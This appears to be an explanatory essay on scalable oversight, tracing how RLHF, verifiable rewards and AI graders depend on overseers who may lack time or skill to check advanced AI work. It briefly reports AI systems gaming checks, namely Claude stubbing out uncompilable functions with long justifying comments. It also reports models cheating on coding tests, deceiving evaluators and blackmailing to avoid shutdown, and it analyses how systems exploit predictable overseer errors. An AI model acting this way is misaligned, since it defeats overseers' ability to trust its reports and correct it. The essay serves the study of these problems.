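# Supervising AI systems beyond one's own capability: why oversight gaps become the central outer alignment problem

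## How AI systems are trained on human judgment

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding agents, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. This makes it good at continuing text but not yet at doing what a user asks, so developers add a further stage called post-training. In post-training, an overseer judges the model's answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. The overseer can be a person, a group or another AI system.

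Training AI systems on human judgment depends on the overseer being able to tell good work from bad. Almost anyone can judge a short summary or a polite reply, but the overseer may lack the time or skill to judge a long proof or a large change to a piece of software. The oversight gap is the difference between the work that needs checking and the work the overseer has the time and ability to check.

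### One training cycle

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In a video game the points can serve as the reward, but many goals come with no such number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to write a formula over the robot's sensor readings that captures a well-scrambled egg, although a person knows one on sight.

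The researchers had contractors with no special expertise watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and pick the better clip. Each choice took three to five seconds. The researchers then trained a second network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward. This second network is a reward model, a model that learns to predict human ratings and whose scores are then used to train another model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

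The same idea, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the standard way to turn language models into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate them. The feedback cycle then began with the model producing several answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranking between four and nine of them from best to worst. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

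The InstructGPT reward model was itself a language model, altered to put out a single number r instead of text. Its training used a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero gives one half. In an invented example, the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers A. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the contractor's actual choice. If the contractor picks A, the penalty is about 0.20 and the scores hardly change. If the contractor had picked B, the penalty would have been about 1.70, and training would have changed the scores much more,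 raising B's and lowering A's. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 0.82. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to estimate who will win.

With the reward model in place, the language model answers fresh prompts for which nobody has ranked anything. The reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had merely imitated the contractors:

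$$\text{training score} = r(\text{answer}) - \beta \ln \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{P_{\text{start}}(\text{answer})}$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the new model gives ten times as often as the starting model did loses about 2.3β points. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and training hard enough against it will produce answers that score well because the estimate is wrong. Developers can then collect comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

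Training on human judgments worked very well by the standards of 2022. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the judgments were noisy. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted contractors' choices 72% of the time when trained on those contractors' rankings, and 70% of the time when not. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for noise from the start by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, but errors that most raters share remain because the reward model cannot distinguish them from preferences.

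Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted.

### Rewards from tests and from AI graders

As of 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he was still revising in September 2026, describes RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside imitation of good answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

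In that newer method, a program checks the model's work. It compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. In the simplest version, a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The model attempts each problem many times, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the scores don't distinguish good attempts from bad, so developers often keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Lambert and his collaborators named the method in the autumn of 2024. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made it famous in January 2025, used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million to pretrain its base model. Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of the computing since then. Many developers have dropped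 the penalty for drifting from the starting model, since this kind of reward is harder to exploit than a learned one.

Automatic tests require a standard to check answers against. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the method's success to mathematics and coding, where a final answer or a test suite determines correctness. Even in these fields, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer might want to reward qualities other than correctness, such as style or the length of the reasoning.

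Developers increasingly have language models grade open-ended work against written standards. The earliest documented large-scale case is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Lambert describes two uses of its list of principles, the "constitution". In the first, the model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own answer using a principle, then trains on the final revision. In the second, a language model reads a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices are used to train a reward model, just as a human contractor's choices would be.

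A rubric is a narrower standard, usually made for a single prompt. Lambert reprints one for a user who asks, as a museum curator, for five obscure artifacts to put in an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Some of its items are hard rules (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period), and others are softer, such as language that stimulates curiosity. The grader scores the answer on each item. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual reward as a weighted sum:

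$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, c_k the k-th criterion, s the grader's score on it and w_k its weight. In an invented case with weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the two heavier criteria and fails the lightest earns 8 out of 10. Shan and Shao regard constitutions and rubrics as the same object at different levels of detail. A constitution lays down what counts before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric narrows that down once the prompt is known.

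AI graders are cheap and consistent, but they can also be consistently wrong. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while AI ratings have low noise and high bias. A grader with a blind spot will repeat the same mistake across thousands of answers, and the effects can surface later in the trained model. This may partly explain why large training operations still use human data, though Lambert notes that nobody has properly studied the reasons. Giving the grader a detailed rubric does not make its judgments correct. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* observes that training still rewards passing the rubric as that particular grader applies it, and rewards the quality the rubric stands for only indirectly.

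Training with tests and graders still depends on human judgment, but at an earlier stage. Somebody has to choose the tests, approve the principles and decide that the grader is good enough, and that person can lack time or expertise just as a contractor can.

### Outer and inner alignment

When a trained system behaves badly, the fault may lie in the training objective or in what the system learned from it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named these problems outer and inner alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective captures what people want, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective rather than some other goal.

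*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot for which only outer alignment fails. Its designers want a clean office but reward it for not seeing any mess, so it shuts its eyes. Its inner alignment is intact because it pursues exactly the objective they gave it, and more training would only make it more reliable at shutting its eyes. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend.

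To illustrate inner alignment failing alone, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to find its way through mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which is what the designers want. But every door in the training mazes is red, so "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the system may competently make its way to a red object instead of a door. Every training run was scored correctly, so an overseer with unlimited time would have trained the same system.

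Hubinger and colleagues used "inner alignment" more strictly than is necessary in many discussions, applying it to trained networks that themselves search through options for those that score well on an objective of their own. The broader sense concerns any system that has learned a goal other than the training objective. It covers the maze example whether or not the network searches this way.

Outer alignment can fail in two ways under RLHF. The reward model can mispredict what raters would choose, which more comparisons may fix. Raters can also choose the worse answer because they cannot tell which is better. In that case, more comparisons from the same raters train the reward model to make the same mistake with greater confidence.

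### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight now refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable as systems come to outperform their overseers. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed it among five practical problems in AI safety, using the term for the difficulty of supervising a system when there is too little time to evaluate all its work thoroughly. Their example was an office-cleaning robot, which would ideally aim for whatever would satisfy its user after a few hours' close inspection. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot must learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. It should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.

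They therefore suggested letting a system see its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts and learn which easily measured signs predict the reward on the rest. A year later, Christiano and colleagues learned a reward model from comparisons on under 1% of interactions (Amodei and Christiano worked on both papers). This is a good answer to that version of the problem, which assumes that the designer either knows the right objective or can evaluate it, even if only with great effort. For example, the user could inspect the office properly given enough hours.

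*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills relevant to the task. Supervision must work even when a model has important knowledge or abilities that its overseers lack, and even when it is acting to mislead them. Under this definition, spending more on supervision may not help, because someone who cannot follow the work may still judge it wrongly after a hundred more hours. The paper also reports a small experiment in which people answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot.

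The emphasis had begun to shift before then from the cost of human oversight to people's ability to check a system's work. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) treats oversight of existing systems largely as a way to save human effort. It treats oversight of a future artificial general intelligence as a safety problem, since people might no longer be able to tell whether the system was acting in their interest. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey of the field, still names both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) frames the problem around tasks that are too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

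*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) models what people truly want as a function f that is hard for them to compute and easy for an AI system. An overseer who cannot compute f may still be able to check an answer that comes with the right evidence. For example, finding settings for a thousand switches that satisfy a long list of conditions can be extremely hard, but anyone can check proposed settings against the list. Most earlier theorists looked for evidence of this sort and assumed that the AI system could already compute f. According to the 2026 paper, this assumption skips a step, because the system must first learn f, and its training has to come from overseers who cannot compute f themselves.

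## When checking the work takes more time or skill than the overseer has

An overseer may have the skill to judge a piece of work but not the time, or she may be unable to judge it however much time she has. An employer can ease a shortage of time by paying for more reviewers or slowing the system down, but money helps much less when the overseer lacks the skill.

Whether an overseer's lack of time or lack of skill matters depends on what the check requires. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so that checking it takes no judgment. Other checks are slow but possible. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from First Proof, a challenge that specialists had set. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review", so someone who knows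 the field has to work through each argument.

Some work can't be verified until its consequences arrive. Suppose an AI system recommends a pension reform and predicts its effect on savings in thirty years. Experts can look for mistakes in the reasoning, but nobody can find out today whether the reform will work. Training requires a score now, so the overseer has to score how good the recommendation looks. From her position, this is a shortage of skill rather than time, because more study wouldn't settle the question.

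### The arithmetic of review

In an invented example, an AI agent writes 10,000 lines of code a day. A reviewer reads 2,000 of them and catches 70% of the flaws in what she reads. If the flaws lie evenly through the code, then

$$\text{share of flaws caught} = \frac{\text{lines read}}{\text{lines written}} \times \text{share noticed} = \frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000} \times 0.7 = 14\%$$

A reviewer who can check 1,400 lines a day covers 14% of an agent's output when it writes 10,000 lines a day, but only 7% when it writes 20,000. Suppose there is one flaw in every 500 lines, and she catches every flaw in the lines she checks. She catches 2.8 flaws a day in both cases, but the number she misses rises from 17.2 to 37.2. A manager who counts only the flaws she reports will not see this increase.

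The fraction of lines she reads reflects her limited time, and the 0.7 reflects her limited skill. With four more reviewers like her, the team could read all of the original 10,000 lines, but it would still miss 30% of the flaws. Having a second reviewer read every line would raise the share caught to 91% (1 − 0.3²) if the two miss flaws independently, but the share would stay at 70% if they miss the same ones.

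The reviewer can also catch more flaws by choosing what to read. If half of the flaws are in one fifth of the code and she knows which fifth, she catches 35% instead of 14%. But knowing where to look is also a skill, and she may have less of it when the code comes from a system whose mistakes don't resemble her colleagues'.

### What replaces reading

Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Anthropic's Claude translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, with up to about 64 copies of the model working at once. The original came to 535,496 lines without comments, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the job took 11 days. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner is describing his employer's product.)

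The hypothetical reviewer, who reads 2,000 lines a day, would need 268 working days to read the original code. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take her 505 working days, or more than two years. In 11 days she would have read about 2% of them. At its peak, Claude wrote around 1,300 lines a minute, so in a minute and a half it produced about as much as she could read in a day.

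Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. A full run on Linux made nearly 1.4 million checks. He merged the translation once every test passed on every platform, after confirming that the tests were really running. Before that, two other copies of Claude had reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. The Rust compiler added a further check, since it rejects many memory errors that Zig lets through.

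Sumner himself focused mostly on the process. He read the translation guide, watched the agents' output, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. He also read a lot of the new code side by side with the old. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, when he asked Claude to get all the components to compile, it began replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner noticed that the workarounds came with suspiciously long comments. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

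The translation is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, and Sumner's team has fixed all of them. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. One of those 19 failures came from a line that looks almost the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs it, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users install. A tired reviewer comparing the two files could easily have missed it, so reading everything would not have guaranteed a better result.

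The Bun port is good evidence that tests can replace most reading when a working program already defines the right behavior. It is weaker evidence about new software, for which nobody has a million ready-made checks. The count of 19 regressions also includes only those that somebody had noticed by July.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before they enter the shared code. The data covered 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers took up AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after adoption, then subtract the change over the same months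 among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI probably does not account for all of this increase, because developers chose when to adopt the tools, and the researchers' main estimate of the gain for a given developer is a factor of 1.46, with some methods giving less. Whatever the cause, the load on each reviewer doubled, because the company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

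| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These figures closely fit the assumption that each reviewer has a fixed amount of attention. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer. If each reviewer kept commenting on the same number of pull requests while the volume grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, the share with comments would fall from 39% to about 19%, close to the observed 21%.

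The code did not get visibly worse. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, the human reviews may never have caught much, or the damage may take longer to appear. He et al. claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They studied one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, and they expect its productivity gain to be above the industry average.

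### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics ought to be one of the easiest fields in which to replace reading with a mechanical check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

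About 156 of the 372 results (42%) came with a complete proof in Lean. Lean checks the steps of those proofs, but someone still has to check that each one proves the right statement. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean would accept a correct proof that this is true of every even number between 2 and 1,000, even if the file were titled "Goldbach's conjecture". According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October no one had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

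Comparing statements is much less work than reading proofs. In August OpenAI published ten results across 249 pages, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that each came with a Lean proof. A mathematician who trusts Lean could read only the definitions and theorem statements. The other 58% of results in the October release can't be checked this way and need expert readers.

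Problems turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, and revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays the site Retraction Watch, says OpenAI found it in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is only 2.4%, but the number of known errors depends on how much anyone has read, as with the invented code reviewer. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

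At the end of November the reported figures were still three withdrawals and about 42% with formal proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some of the manuscripts are hard to check. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. Although he was an expert on the problem, the obstacle for him was closer to a lack of skill than a lack of time.

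Kostakos (2026) observes in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers under pressure used clear prose as a quick sign of clear thinking, which worked tolerably well while good prose took effort to write. AI systems now remove that effort, and one author can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. That would remove a misleading signal, but reviewers would still need another way to decide what deserves their time.

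A later result from OpenAI shows how far people can get in checking a formal proof they do not fully understand. On 26 October the company announced that a model had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use every day has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five outside physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. If they matched the Lean version to the problem correctly, then five people reliably confirmed an argument they did not fully understand, as overseers of more capable systems will need to do.

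The same method falls short in a different way when people want to know *why* a result is true. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Anyone who studies the paper is therefore studying an argument that the computer did not check. Hansen still believes that the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

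### Answer keys that experts got wrong

A program that grades answers against a faulty key can reject correct answers and accept ones that repeat the key's mistakes. Two well-known benchmarks show how often this can happen even when experts prepare the key and have time to check it.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with tests that check whether a solution works. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after paying professional developers to screen out unfair problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a particular function name that isn't in the problem description. Those 82 problems are 16% of the whole set, and that doesn't count any flawed ones among the problems that models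 usually passed. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned from specialists. When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, Epoch reported that second reviews had found errors in about 5% of a random sample of problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. In that version, 43 of the original 50 problems remained in the hardest tier.

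More work eventually exposed these errors, but the experts who approved the keys had not run out of time. They had looked at the problem and believed the answer was right. An overseer who lacks the skill for a particular case often can't tell that she lacks it, so she won't ask for more time or for help.

OpenAI found the bad tests by looking at problems that models kept failing. If the models had learned to give the answers that the flawed tests accepted, there would have been no failures to draw anyone's attention.

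### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Much of the hope for human oversight depends on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that this holds across much of life. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and reviewing a research paper takes much less time than doing the research. If the same is true of alignment research, he argued, people could leave much of it to AI systems and concentrate on evaluating the results.

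He also pointed to computer science, where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class called NP. The earlier example of the thousand switches belongs to this class. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, checking a solution to those problems is easier than finding one.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that this evidence is circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends is enough. But no method can determine for every program whether it will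 stop, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

A defender of Leike can answer that the overseer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. She can reject any program that doesn't come with a proof that it stops. This works whenever the system can supply such a proof, and it is more or less what the Yang–Mills committee did. But she must then also reject good work for which no checkable proof exists, which for a pension reform would mean rejecting every proposal.

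Wentworth had questioned the consumer examples earlier in 2022. Portable air conditioners with a single hose blow air out of the room, which draws warm air in from outside, but buyers rate them highly. They feel the cold air in front of the machine and don't notice the warm air coming in under the door. Shoppers can easily evaluate only the qualities they can notice. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind learning from human preferences, thought the loss of cooling was smaller than Wentworth did, and Wentworth ran an experiment to measure it.

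Leike's case is strongest where an easy check covers everything that matters, as with a formal proof of the right theorem or a translation of a program that already has thorough tests. Wentworth's is strongest where one hidden flaw can spoil the work, as in security. A reviewer can reject a program after finding one vulnerability, but to approve it she has to be confident that there are none, while someone planting one needs to understand only that part of the program. Wentworth's case is also strong for long-term policy, because a plausible plan is easy to write and nobody can yet observe the result. Expert review falls somewhere between. A mathematician can usually read a proof in less time than it would have taken to find it, but that advantage shrinks when the proof is badly written.

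Both men compared the difficulty of producing work with the difficulty of judging it. But even when work is much easier to judge than to produce, judging it may still be more than an overseer can manage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result takes a person 1,000 hours to produce and 10 hours to check. An AI system that produces 100 such results a day creates 1,000 hours of checking every day. Some results in OpenAI's manuscripts take longer to check than to produce. The model needed the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result on average, while a careful expert may need weeks to check one. Leike did not expect people to keep up unaided, so he planned for AI systems to help with the evaluation. This works only if people can tell when that help is wrong.

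## Why many researchers see this as the central problem of outer alignment

When an overseer approves one bad piece of code, the harm usually stops with that code. When her approval is also the reward in training, the system learns to write more code like it. This is why many alignment researchers see the oversight gap as the central problem of outer alignment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training strengthens whatever the overseer rewards.
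2. For open-ended work, no reward exists except someone's judgment.
3. An overseer's judgment becomes unreliable where the system outperforms her.
4. So the training objective departs from what people want in just those cases.

The claim that training strengthens whatever earns reward is mostly conceptual, because it describes how reinforcement learning works. A score the overseer gives by mistake has the same effect on training as a correct one.

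Whether open-ended work has any other reward depends on what "open-ended" means. One definition comes from Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who calls a task "fuzzy" in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) if no simple algorithm or hard-coded rule provides an adequate training signal. Giving health advice is fuzzy, but playing the board game Go is not, because the rules determine who won. DeepMind could train AlphaGo Zero on wins and losses alone, even though the program probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognize as good. If "open-ended" means fuzzy, the second premise is true by definition. Which tasks are fuzzy is an empirical question, and the answer changes whenever someone builds a good automatic check.

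The argument depends mostly on the premise about unreliable judgment, which is empirical. Milder versions of the problem are familiar. A commenter on Cotra's post compares the overseer to a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but little about law, and the AI system to her lawyer. A business owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually get a better one. The commenter doesn't think people have found a good solution to this problem, though they have had centuries to work on it.

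### What kind of unreliability matters

An overseer can succeed despite being less capable than the system, as AlphaGo Zero shows, at least where the rules supply the score. *Informed oversight* (2016), an entry by the LessWrong contributor jessicat, explains why a more capable overseer can still fail. A professor may be a much better scholar than her student and still not notice that he copied a paragraph from a book she has never read.

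The entry gives a condition under which the overseer's scores are safe to train on. Let U(y) be the true value of a piece of work y, and B(y) the overseer's score for it. B is an "efficient" estimate relative to the system if the system cannot predict which way the overseer will be wrong. In that case, aiming for a high B is equivalent to aiming for a high U.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system can propose either of two pension plans, one worth 6 points and the other worth 4 but presented with very confident forecasts. If the overseer's errors are equally likely to favor either plan, the better plan will win on average. But if she reliably adds 3 points for confident forecasts, the worse plan scores 7 and training reinforces confident forecasts. The premise is therefore more accurate if limited to cases where the system can learn which mistakes the overseer makes. Systems that know more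 than their overseers will find more of these cases.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a common source of predictable mistakes. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. An overseer who wants people to retire comfortably might reward plans that promise high returns because she believes high returns lead to comfortable retirements. If she is wrong, she is rewarding the wrong thing in every plan she sees.

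Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion concerns only the training objective, and the trained system might turn out better than its objective. Ansh Radhakrishnan, writing in 2023 with colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, observed that ordinary machine learning relies heavily on labelers who are more capable than the model. But he noted two ways weak labels might still work. Labelers could label only the cases they are confident about, or the real pattern in the data could be easier for the model to learn than the labelers' biases. Researchers can therefore try to strengthen the overseer or to make the system generalize well from flawed supervision. Radhakrishnan recommended combining the two.

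### From writing goals down to keeping the overseer competent

Early alignment research mostly concerned a different problem, that a powerful system might satisfy the goal its designer wrote down in a way the designer never intended. Researchers used deliberately modest test cases, such as filling a cauldron without flooding the room, or copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Nobody found a formula for such a goal that a powerful planner could safely maximize.

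In 2016, Amodei and colleagues still classed scalable oversight separately from problems caused by a wrong objective, such as reward hacking and harmful side effects. They treated it as a problem with objectives that are impractical to evaluate often.

In posts from the same period, Paul Christiano started with the overseer instead. He assumed an overseer who was smarter than the system and made good decisions, and asked how she should score the system's behavior so that its best strategy would be to make good decisions too. This approach doesn't require anyone to write the goal down, but each improved system needs an overseer smarter than it is. Christiano proposed that a person use several copies of the current system as assistants while she trained a slightly better one.

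The 2017 experiments with human comparisons showed that people could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip that nobody knew how to specify. A year later, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a research program on this result in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). To create agents that behave as their users intend, they proposed learning the reward from the user instead of writing it by hand. Because the user's feedback then defines the goal, any mistake in the feedback becomes part of the goal.

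By 2021 language models had made the difficulty concrete. Cotra's example was GPT-3, which had been trained on a vast amount of text about illnesses and remedies. It could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate them instead. The obvious remedy was to train it on human feedback, but it was unclear how people with less medical knowledge than the model could draw out its best advice or tell when they had succeeded. Cotra proposed practicing on tasks where a model's knowledge falls between that of two groups of people, an approach researchers call sandwiching. The less expert group would supervise the model, and the experts would show how well this had worked. One commenter who set inner alignment aside called people's inability to evaluate outcomes reliably "the big problem".

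Meanwhile, getting AI to understand human values had become a less pressing problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) recalls that in 2019 the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating whether AI could ever do this. Language models then learned much of it from human writing. A current model can recognize that a person who asks for a full cauldron doesn't want a flooded room. But a model that understands what people want may still learn to do whatever gets their approval instead.

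In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, co-led by Jan Leike, to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike explained why the team was needed in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview by Daniel Filan. He expected reinforcement learning from human feedback to stop working at some point, because it relies on people understanding in detail what the system is doing. The team disbanded well before the four years were up, and Leike now leads alignment research at Anthropic.

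The meaning of "outer alignment" has shifted as the problem has changed. When a 2019 paper named outer and inner alignment, outer alignment covered any mismatch between the training objective and what people want. Evan Hubinger, that paper's first author, now also works at Anthropic. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) describes outer alignment as "the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than you are".

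### Alignment "on easy mode"

Hubinger explains that when an overseer can read a record of a system's work and tell whether it is acceptable, she has ground truth, meaning the correct answer rather than the one she believes correct. She can then fix any problem and check again. Without ground truth, she can't reliably find problems or confirm that a fix worked. Hubinger did not think anyone had really reached that point by late 2025. AI help made some records much easier to review, but only because the models were doing so much that the records were long. Overseers lacked time but still had the skill to judge the work.

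Leike gave a similar assessment in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*, a mostly optimistic essay. In early 2025, he had been nervous enough about the effects of reinforcement learning to write an internal memo at Anthropic. Models at the time cheated on coding tests and deceived people in evaluations, and most would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. He now thinks the memo aged badly.

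Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI system receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another AI system then grades the transcript. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models from that May, and OpenAI's and Google's models had improved too. Blackmail and similar behavior fell to roughly zero after Anthropic added some fairly simple training data. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and he is judging his own employer's work, but he also had reason to look for bad news.

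He nevertheless calls all this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Anthropic's researchers rely on that understanding when they write training data, read records of the models' behavior and decide whether a change has helped. Without it, he writes, the work would feel like improving a score on a test they could not see and did not fully trust.

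Leike also reports that his team focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels do not benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so their methods had nothing to improve. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether the methods work. It does show that they are difficult to test, because researchers need tasks that are hard to judge but for which they already have trustworthy answers.

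### What perfect oversight would leave unsolved

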